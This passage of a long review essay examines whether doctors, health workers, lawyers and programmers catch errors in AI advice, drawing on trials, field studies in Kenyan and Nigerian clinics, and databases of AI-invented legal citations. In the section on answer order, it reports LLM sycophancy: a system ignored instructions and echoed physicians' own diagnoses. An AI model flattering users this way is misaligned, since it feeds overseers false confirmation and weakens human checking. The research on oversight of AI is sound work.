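The finding that doctors did poorly when the list's first diagnosis was wrong has the same weakness, because the formats erred on different cases. The list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and those mistakes may have been unusually tempting. Still, the result is striking, because in three of the seven the correct diagnosis was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like all the possibilities and so discourage doctors from thinking of others. That may explain some of the failures, but it doesn't explain why doctors would miss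 a correct diagnosis that was on the list.

### What the reader can check

Khanna and colleagues' experiment is the cleaner test of explanations because it changed only whether one accompanied the recommendation. Spitzer and colleagues changed the prompt, which also changed some of the diagnoses. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, people used correct advice more when it came with an explanation. When the advice was wrong, the students did somewhat worse with an explanation, and the radiologists did about the same.

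The remaining difference may depend on whether readers could check what the explanations said. In one example from Khanna's experiment, a 68-year-old man had a past heart attack and very high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. The LLM favoured atorvastatin, a statin, over fenofibrate, which acts more strongly on triglycerides. Its explanation repeated his laboratory values correctly, but the recommendation rested on a rule that statins take priority in patients at very high risk whose cholesterol is above target. Students who didn't know when that rule applies could confirm every number in the explanation without knowing whether the conclusion was right.

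The radiologists had more information they could check. In one of Spitzer's examples, the LLM diagnosed a melanoma of the eye that had spread through the body. Its reasoning cited a mass in the eye socket, masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and several years of blindness in that eye. A radiologist could find each of these in the description, look at the scan, and judge from experience whether they supported that diagnosis.

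An easily checked claim helps readers catch wrong advice only if they check it. Bihorac describes a case from Qazi's trial of ChatGPT with planted errors, in which a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The flawed advice instead proposed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, that the physicians had never been given. Anyone who looked for the result in the case would not have found it. Physicians given flawed advice still scored well below the others across the six cases, although they may have done better on this one.

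Spitzer's radiologists also gave little sign of judging a diagnosis by its explanation. Given step-by-step reasoning, they followed correct diagnoses 94% of the time if the explanation contained an error and 91% if it did not. Perhaps they already knew the diagnosis and sensibly ignored a flawed argument for it. But the errors did not put them off, and a doctor who doesn't know the diagnosis needs to treat such errors as a warning.

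None of these experiments varied how easy the explanation was to check while keeping the diagnosis the same, so the idea remains a hypothesis. It fits the earlier result from Chanda's experiment, where physicians checked a cited passage but often gave up a right answer when they thought the passage supported the LLM's wrong one. An explanation helps detection most when a wrong answer produces a visible error in it, such as a reference to a test that nobody did, and the reader has the knowledge and time to look for that error.

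Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs' explanations can be unfaithful to how the model made its decision, so a sound argument doesn't prove that the AI reached its answer that way. A doctor who finds no fault in the reasoning learns that a case can be made for the diagnosis, which is often true of wrong diagnoses as well.

### Stating how sure the AI is

If an AI showed how uncertain its advice was, doctors would know which advice to check most carefully. To test this, Khanna and colleagues showed about half of their students only the LLM's first choice of drug. The others saw its top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. The table again shows the average probability that students assigned to the correct drug.

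| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First choice only | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| First choice with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two choices with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two choices with probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Showing probabilities without explanations helped students when the AI was wrong. They gave the correct drug 18.2% of the time, compared with 10.4% without them, a statistically significant difference. But they were also less likely to accept correct advice, and because correct advice was much more common, the two effects almost cancelled out.

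Adding an explanation removed much of the protection. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points in the groups that saw probabilities and by 3.1 points in the groups that did not. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the harm from explanations worse. They suggest that a figure like 70% leaves readers in doubt, and a persuasive explanation then convinces them that the AI is right.

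The table supports a milder conclusion. Under wrong advice, scores fell by 6.6 points with explanations among students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Students who saw probabilities also started with higher scores, so their proportional drop was only slightly larger, at 36% compared with 30%. Among students who got explanations, those who also saw probabilities still did better, at 11.6% compared with 7.3%. If a hospital has already decided to show explanations and is mainly concerned about wrong advice, these results give it no reason to hide the probabilities.

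Some of the benefit may have come from seeing a second drug rather than from caution. The model in the paper treats both formats as giving the same information, but only the students who saw probabilities also saw a second drug. If that drug was correct, a student who copied the LLM's probabilities would give it 30% without noticing any error, while a student who copied a single wrong recommendation would give it 0%.

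Doctors can use an AI's stated confidence to decide which advice to check only if the AI is right more often when it is more confident. In an analysis by Khanna and colleagues, this was barely true of GPT-4o, which was right on 74.4% of its more confident recommendations, about half of the total, compared with 73% overall. A doctor who accepted those recommendations and checked only the rest would have missed about half of the errors. A confidence score didn't protect the laypeople in Xu's skin cancer study from wrong advice either.

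A signal that tracked accuracy more closely might work better. The accuracy cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, are based on this idea.

### Before or after the doctor's own opinion

Khanna's students answered before they saw the AI's answer, and wrong advice still strongly influenced them. Answering first therefore doesn't guarantee that people will resist wrong advice, though they might resist even less if they saw the AI's answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine.

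The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers set up as a collaborator. In the AI-first group, they pasted the case into the system and read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. In the human-first group, they answered using their usual reference sources, pasted in the case with their answers, and then kept or revised those answers. The system could show its opinion and the physician's side by side, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis.

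Physicians in the human-first group scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% afterwards. The AI-first group scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect a patient most directly, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

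The study by Everett and colleagues doesn't show that physicians catch more errors when the AI goes first, because the researchers planted no errors and the system was at least as accurate as the physicians who used it. When advice is that good, presenting it in a way that makes physicians follow it more closely will raise their scores, but the same presentation would lower their scores when the advice is wrong. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. This too may only show that early advice has more influence. In Xu's dermatology study, physicians also seemed to defer more when the AI answered first, but the effect was not statistically significant.

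Physicians who answer first can still use good advice. In a simulated consultation about chest pain, doctors revised their diagnoses after hearing from a ChatGPT-like assistant and made better decisions, according to Stanford HAI's *Doctors Receptive to AI Collaboration in Simulated Clinical Case without Introducing Bias* (2024). In Everett's human-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's opinion. They fell in 12, about 8% of the group's cases, even though the advice was generally good.

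A drawback of the human-first order was that the AI's opinion was no longer independent of the physician's. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. In the human-first group, the system's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, even though it had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers, compared with 3% in the AI-first group. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, which can arise when training rewards answers that people like.

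This could make errors harder to catch. Suppose a physician wrongly suspects pneumonia and tells the AI so before asking for its opinion. If the AI's list then includes pneumonia, the physician may take that as independent confirmation, even though the AI included it partly because the physician mentioned it. The AI's sycophancy could also explain the lower scores in the human-first group, since those physicians may have received worse advice rather than resisted good advice. Testing a system that forms its opinion from the case alone, and shows it only after the physician has answered, would separate the two explanations. Such a system would also give the physician an independent second opinion.

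One physician in the AI-first group caught the system wrongly describing a patient as having a fever. The physician pointed out that the case reported none, and the system withdrew the claim. The patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The error was small, but a reader could find it by comparing the advice with the case.

### A machine's advice or a specialist's

The simplest way to change the presentation is to change the stated source of the advice. Labelling advice as AI-generated might lead physicians to check it more carefully if they trust machines less than colleagues, or less carefully if they trust machines more.

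Telling doctors that advice comes from an AI seems to have little effect on how much they trust or follow it. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, senior doctors who also teach. They rated consultation advice from an AI as highly as advice from a human specialist, and adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human. In Gaube's experiment, an AI label also made no significant difference to diagnoses.

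Physicians may have adopted advice from the AI and the specialist at similar rates because they judged each recommendation on its merits, or because they accepted most advice regardless of its source. The many wrong diagnoses after inaccurate advice in Gaube's experiment suggest the second explanation. Treating the two sources alike would be right if they were equally reliable and made similar kinds of error, but doctors can seldom know whether that is true of the system they are using.

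Given these results, a notice saying "generated by AI" is unlikely to improve detection much. But the results don't show that an AI's advice is as easy to check as a colleague's, because Gaube's experiment presented both in the same written form. If Khanna and colleagues are right, an LLM's fluent text lacks the signs of doubt that help people judge a colleague's explanation, however the text is labelled.

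## What happens in ordinary clinical practice?

In the experiments described so far, the researchers knew which advice was wrong, usually because they had made it wrong themselves. In ordinary practice, nobody plants errors, and often nobody learns what the right advice was. A patient with a cough may recover whether or not the antibiotic was necessary. Hospital software records when doctors override advice, but not whether the advice was right. Wrong advice that a doctor accepted is even harder to find, because it looks the same in the record as good advice.

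Researchers therefore usually ask other doctors to read the records and judge what happened, and these doctors often disagree. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had two physicians rate each of 1,387 visits to Kenyan clinics. The pairs agreed on whether the diagnosis or treatment contained an error only modestly more often than expected by chance.

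Assessments of an LLM's advice can also depend on whether the assessor has examined the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared care plans that Nigerian health workers wrote before and after receiving advice from an LLM. Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 patients found significantly fewer errors in the plans written with the LLM's help, but physicians who had examined the same patients found no significant improvement.

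### Drug and sepsis warnings

Prescribing software has produced the most data, because it records every warning that a clinician dismisses. In 2014, Nanji and colleagues reported that American clinicians overrode 53% of about 157,000 warnings they received while prescribing for outpatients. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. On these figures, clinicians wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all warnings.

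Clinicians overrode 77% of warnings about allergies and 78% of warnings about drugs or doses unsuited to a patient's kidney function. The reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. Clinicians therefore dismissed warnings that were mostly sound about as often as warnings that were mostly unnecessary.

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation. If nine in ten warnings don't matter, a doctor who dismisses them all unread is right nine times in ten and saves a good deal of time. The habit causes harm only when a warning does matter, and those warnings look much like the others.

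Sepsis warnings can create the same problem. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on about 38,000 hospital stays. At the threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of the stays, and staff who followed up every warning would have examined about eight patients for each true case. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, so staff would have had to find those cases themselves.

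Alert fatigue protects patients from some false alarms, but doctors who dismiss warnings unread also miss the correct ones. Override figures also don't show how often clinicians change a good prescription because of a wrong warning. Nanji's reviewers, for example, judged only the warnings that clinicians had dismissed. In Lyell's prescribing experiment, medical students made this error more than half the time.

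### AI-drafted replies to patients

Some health systems now use an LLM to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through an online portal. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues tested how well this works in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary care physicians, summarised in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician handled 18 patient messages with drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. Some of the errors were false statements, and others were omissions that could have harmed the patient.

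epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error in the AI-drafted messages, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

For each faulty draft, at most nine physicians sent it untouched, but at least 13 left the error in place, so at least four must have edited the draft without fixing the error. A hospital that counts edits as a sign of careful review would wrongly conclude that those physicians had reviewed the draft carefully.

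Clinicians leave most AI-drafted replies to patients unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low use in other live pilots, where clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

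Clinicians' low use of AI drafts limits the harm from errors they miss. If they use a fifth of faulty drafts and miss the error in 70% of those, about one faulty draft in seven reaches a patient with the error still in it. This estimate assumes that they use faulty drafts as often as sound ones. They may well discard the worst drafts, but one with a single wrong fact can be as fluent as any other. Low use would also offer less protection if better drafts persuaded clinicians to use more of them.

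A later analysis compared AI drafts with the replies doctors wrote, drawing on 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). The drafts often missed the clinical context and needed editing, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026). The comparison shows how much there is to correct, but not how many errors doctors miss when they have a draft in front of them.

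### LLM advice in Kenyan clinics

The best field evidence on LLMs comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most of its patients. In 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that sent visit notes to an LLM and returned its comments when the clinician clicked a button.

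In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September of that year. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinician's final record. But in 118 visits, clinicians entirely removed a risk that was in their own first notes.

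58% of the harmful recommendations ended up in the record, even though clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. Some of the 67 may be plans that the clinician had already written and the LLM endorsed. Even so, these clinicians apparently ignored much of the LLM's good advice and let through more than half of its harmful advice.

Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 randomly chosen uses of the same version. It could assess 99 of them and rated none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs had been harmful by the team's standards, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers must have used different standards or seen different kinds of cases. A clinic that relied on the internal audit would have concluded that the assistant gave no unsafe advice for its clinicians to catch.

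In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of the tool that ran in the background of every visit. A green tick meant no concern, a yellow bell offered optional advice, and a red pop-up meant the clinician had to read the advice before continuing. Korom and colleagues, of Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

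At first, showing clinicians the red alerts made almost no difference. The tool also ran invisibly for the comparison group, so the researchers could compare the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. This was initially 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then sent coaches and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts.

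Under this measure, every unresolved red alert counts as a failure, even if the alert was wrong and the clinician was right to reject it. The tool did issue wrong alerts. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Another wrote, "It improves quality but also can mislead." Across both groups, the reviewers found a diagnostic error in only 46% of the visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis. The alert may still have been useful in some of the other visits. But clinicians were under pressure to clear red alerts, which gave them a reason to comply with bad ones.

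Reviewers also found a diagnostic error in 21% of the visits where the tool's last response on the diagnosis was a green tick, and a treatment error in 34% of the visits where its last response on treatment was green. A clinician who took a green tick as proof of good care would have made many omission errors.

The study's patient safety reports are weak evidence of how much harmful advice clinicians followed, because staff file them only when they notice harm or a near miss. The seven reports about patients in the group with the tool came from more than 20,000 visits, and none described advice that had created a new risk. In three cases, the tool had failed to suggest something safer, as when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. In three others, it had given useful warnings that the clinician missed or ignored. The earlier review covered only 1,469 visits but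 found harmful recommendations in 115 of them, 67 of which appeared in the final record.

### A randomised trial of the same tool

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. This time nobody rewarded or pressed clinicians to follow the advice. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the result slightly favoured the tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

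The trial also examined what clinicians did with the advice. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

| Panel's view of the alert | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed partly | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Not followed | 232 |

The two halves of the table are separate counts, but together they limit how many overrides could have been good catches. Clinicians completely rejected 232 alerts, and only 42 alerts were unsafe, so at most 18% of those rejections can have caught unsafe advice. Another 40 alerts were neutral, so at least 150 of the rejections were of appropriate advice. The panel judged the clinician's response justified in only 28% of the 1,000 cases. It faulted 716 responses, far more than the number of complete rejections,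 so it must also have faulted many clinicians who partly followed an alert.

Most of the lost benefit in this trial therefore came from clinicians rejecting good advice. A manager might reasonably respond by pushing clinicians to comply more, as Penda had done before. That would help as long as more than nine in ten alerts are sound, but it would also make clinicians less likely to catch the unsound ones.

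### Sorting good suggestions from bad in Nigeria

Abaluck and colleagues measured more directly whether health workers could tell good advice from bad. At two clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas saw 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a care plan, read an LLM's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then re-examined the patient and provided the real treatment, so the health workers' plans did not affect care. The researchers had told the health workers that the feedback could be wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with.

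The LLM suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Another LLM compared each suggestion with the physician's plan and judged that 53% would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 35% would move it further away. The rest were unclear. The health workers followed 34% of the suggestions. The next table gives the share of each kind that they followed, calculated from the study's averages.

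| Subject of the suggestion | Followed if closer to the physician's plan | Followed if further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking helpful suggestions. The bottom row supports this, but it slightly understates their judgement. Unhelpful suggestions were more often about tests and prescriptions, which health workers tended to follow, and helpful ones were more often about history and examination, which they tended to ignore. If both kinds had covered the same mix of subjects, the figures would have been about 37% and 28%. They showed some judgement about drugs and advice to patients, but almost none about tests.

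The physician's plan is an imperfect standard because physicians can be wrong, and some suggestions that differed from their plans may have been reasonable alternatives. Mistakes in the automatic sorting would also make the health workers look less discerning than they were.

The health workers themselves reported an LLM error in only 0.5% of encounters, perhaps because each report required extra paperwork. In 95% of encounters, they said the feedback helped them provide better care. Health workers could also cause harm by misreading good advice. In one case, the LLM advised confirming that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug happened to be right.

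### False findings on medical images

Deployed image-reading software should be easier to study, since a scan or a tissue sample often shows whether a finding was real. Many studies, however, report how many cancers or other abnormalities doctors found with AI, but not what the doctors did when the AI was wrong.

Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 emergency physicians to read 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, first without the AI software's marks and then with them. The software had been running in a Turkish hospital for about 18 months. In 339 cases, physicians initially missed a collapsed lung. After seeing the software's mark, they ordered a CT scan in 62% of those cases. The researchers included only X-rays that the software had read correctly, so the study doesn't show whether physicians would have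 ordered scans as readily after a false mark.

Large screening trials provide an indirect answer. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, which Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, radiologists with AI support found more breast cancers than those without it. Both groups recalled 1.5% of healthy women for further tests. That share should have been higher in the AI group if radiologists had often accepted the AI's false marks. The comparison can't show how they handled individual marks, or how many cancers they overlooked because the AI had not flagged them.

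Results in colonoscopy are less reassuring. As the doctor moves a camera through the bowel, the software marks possible polyps, or growths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, a kind that seldom turns into cancer. These growths were real, but removing them exposed patients to a procedure with little or no benefit. Doctors can't always tell a harmless polyp from a dangerous one by sight, so it may be prudent to remove a polyp once the software has marked it.

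### Does using AI wear down the skill needed to check it?

Doctors can catch what the software misses only by finding it unaided, and they may get worse at this if they rely on the software. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in four Polish colonoscopy centres. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancer, in colonoscopies performed without AI. As Sánchez reports, the 19 experienced doctors found one in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

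The study didn't assign anyone at random, and something else may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez mentions the mix of patients, the season and longer-term trends as possibilities. Doctors may also have used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have polyps, which would have left the unassisted group with easier cases and fewer polyps. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for other factors, but they could adjust only for what was in the records.

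A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in doctors' polyp detection after they used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

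| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the inexperienced doctors had more than a year of additional practice by the last phase, which could have masked a loss, and some of them did few procedures in that phase, so the experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland. The uncertainty in their result allows for a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, while the Polish estimate for adenomas was a 31% fall.

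The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. AI might make doctors search less actively while they are used to having it, and they might search as actively as before once they stop using it. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when they had AI.

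A temporary loss would still matter for human oversight, because it would be present while doctors have AI to check. Neither study tested this directly, since both measured how well doctors found polyps without AI and neither counted the polyps they found after the software had missed them. The Norwegian result is somewhat reassuring, because experienced doctors using AI found about as many polyps as before, but it also means they gained nothing measurable from the software. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing and its false marks tiring, which suggests that alert fatigue can affect image reading too.

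### The legal risk of disagreeing

Doctors who suspect that the AI is wrong must also consider what happens if they override it and are mistaken. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented mock jurors with two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided against the radiologist in the brain bleed case and 78.7% did so in the lung cancer case. In both cases, jurors were more lenient if the AI had missed the problem too.

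The radiologist made the same mistake regardless of the AI's output, but overriding the AI left evidence that the danger had been detected. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong, presumably because they could then see why a careful doctor might dismiss a flag.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. Doctors who accepted AI advice to provide standard care reduced their risk of being held liable, but those who rejected AI advice to provide unusual care and gave standard care instead got no similar protection.

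These incentives mostly encourage doctors to accept false alarms. A radiologist who orders an unnecessary scan after a false flag faces little legal risk, but one who dismisses a true flag may face a lawsuit. Bernstein worries that doctors will practise defensive medicine, ordering follow-up tests mainly to protect themselves. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said much the same about their own practice. Doctors have less incentive to defer to the AI when it misses a finding, because they can report the finding without dismissing a warning. But if jurors forgive a miss that the AI shared, doctors also face less legal risk in relying on the AI when it flags nothing.

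Mock jurors read short summaries instead of deliberating over real evidence for days, so their verdicts may overstate the risk. The experiments also measured jurors' reactions, not doctors' behaviour. Still, the belief that disagreeing with the AI is dangerous can influence doctors even if it's wrong. Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the blame, though many doctors don't have time to do it. The American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

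### Better or worse than the laboratory?

Clinicians seem to follow less advice in practice than in experiments, whether it is right or wrong. This keeps some errors away from patients, but it doesn't mean that clinicians are better at spotting them. The fairest test of that is to compare how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice. In Chanda's dermatology experiment, physicians followed right advice 64% of the time and wrong advice 35% of the time. Health workers in Nigeria followed right and wrong advice 52% and 35% of the time for prescriptions, and 37% and 34% of the time for all suggestions. They had much less training than Chanda's physicians, and the standard for judging advice right or wrong was rougher, so the setting explains only part of the difference. But no field evidence on LLM advice suggests that people are more discerning in real clinics.

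Responses to drug warnings look different in practice than in the laboratory, but not much better. Students in the prescribing experiment trusted the software too much, while working clinicians dismiss at least half of drug warnings and are often wrong to do so. Results look worst for drafted replies, where about two-thirds to three-quarters of physicians missed each planted error. Such errors currently don't reach patients mainly because clinicians seldom use the drafts.

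The most hopeful evidence comes from breast screening, where AI support did not increase false alarms in the Swedish trial. Screening radiologists do one narrow task all day, can check the AI's advice against the image, and have follow-up tests that show whether they were right. Few people who receive advice from an LLM work under these conditions.

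## Do experts in other fields do better?

Lawyers, programmers and management consultants use the same kinds of AI as doctors, and researchers have measured how well each group checks its answers. If something specific to medicine caused the failures described so far, these professions should do better. Lawyers should do best, because they can check many of an AI's claims in a minute or two.

### Lawyers and invented cases

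Lawyers cite earlier cases to support their arguments, and LLMs sometimes invent cases. Anyone who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist. Yet in 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Since then, courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

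That count comes from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 in late December 2025, and the software vendor Vaquill reports that it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but many involve professionals. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

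None of these numbers is an error rate. With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses false citations that lawyers removed before filing and those that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings drew on AI, either. Some of the increase must come from wider use, since Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges may also have become more suspicious.

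Still, the database shows that an error anyone could find in a minute regularly gets past qualified people, including some judges and arbitrators. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI. Ignorance is no longer a good explanation, because the problem persists, as Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford points out, despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses on AI.

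A better explanation may be that one citation is quick to check, but a whole brief takes a long time. If a lawyer needs two minutes to look up each case and one citation in 100 is fake, the lawyer will spend more than three hours checking for each fake found, and nearly all of that time will seem wasted. Radiologists searching for rare cancers have the same problem.

Checking that a case exists also catches only invented cases. Charlotin's database lists these separately from false quotations and from real cases that a filing misrepresents. To catch a misrepresentation, someone has to read the decision and understand it. Courts probably notice a smaller share of these errors, so the database may undercount them most. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents don't solve the problem. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested tools from two leading providers and found that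 the tools gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time, though newer versions may do better.

Law students who have encountered invented citations seem to check more. In a survey of 380 law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who had encountered several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had encountered none. But students who check more also find more fakes, so the careful habits may have come first.

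### Experiments in law

Experiments better show which errors people leave in their work, although the main ones used students and did not plant errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave 127 law students six realistic assignments to complete with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments. The legal technology site LawNext (2025) reported that the finished work contained 11 pieces of invented material with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI.

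If the assignments were spread evenly, each condition produced about 250 pieces of work, so at most one in 23 of those written with o1-preview contained something invented. The students may have deleted dozens of inventions or only a few, so their detection rate can't be calculated without knowing how many the model produced.

In a second experiment, about 100 law students each wrote a legal memo without AI and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weaker drafts often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. The decline in stronger drafts resembles negative consultation, but part of it may be a statistical effect. The best drafts probably got some of their marks through luck, so their scores would tend to fall on a second marking even if the students had changed nothing.

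Judges who receive computer-generated risk scores are a counterexample. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, finds that the scores have at most a very modest influence on judges and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance.

But judges who ignore a risk score haven't necessarily found a mistake in it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of Virginia, which introduced risk scores to keep more nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges were more lenient than the scores indicated with young defendants and harsher with Black defendants, and the overall incarceration rate did not fall. They were following their own priorities, as doctors do when they dismiss drug warnings without reading them.

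### Programmers and AI-written code

Programmers, unlike doctors and lawyers, can run the AI's work and see what it does. Experiments suggest that they still miss faults. In 2022 Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues, in *Lost at C* (2023), found a much smaller effect among 58 students, whose rate of serious security bugs was at most 10% higher with AI.

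Both experiments are old by AI standards, and they tested people writing code with an assistant. In companies, a colleague usually reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it is added to the shared code. Few controlled experiments have measured how many faults reviewers find in AI-written code, so the best evidence comes from records of how much they review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

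| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

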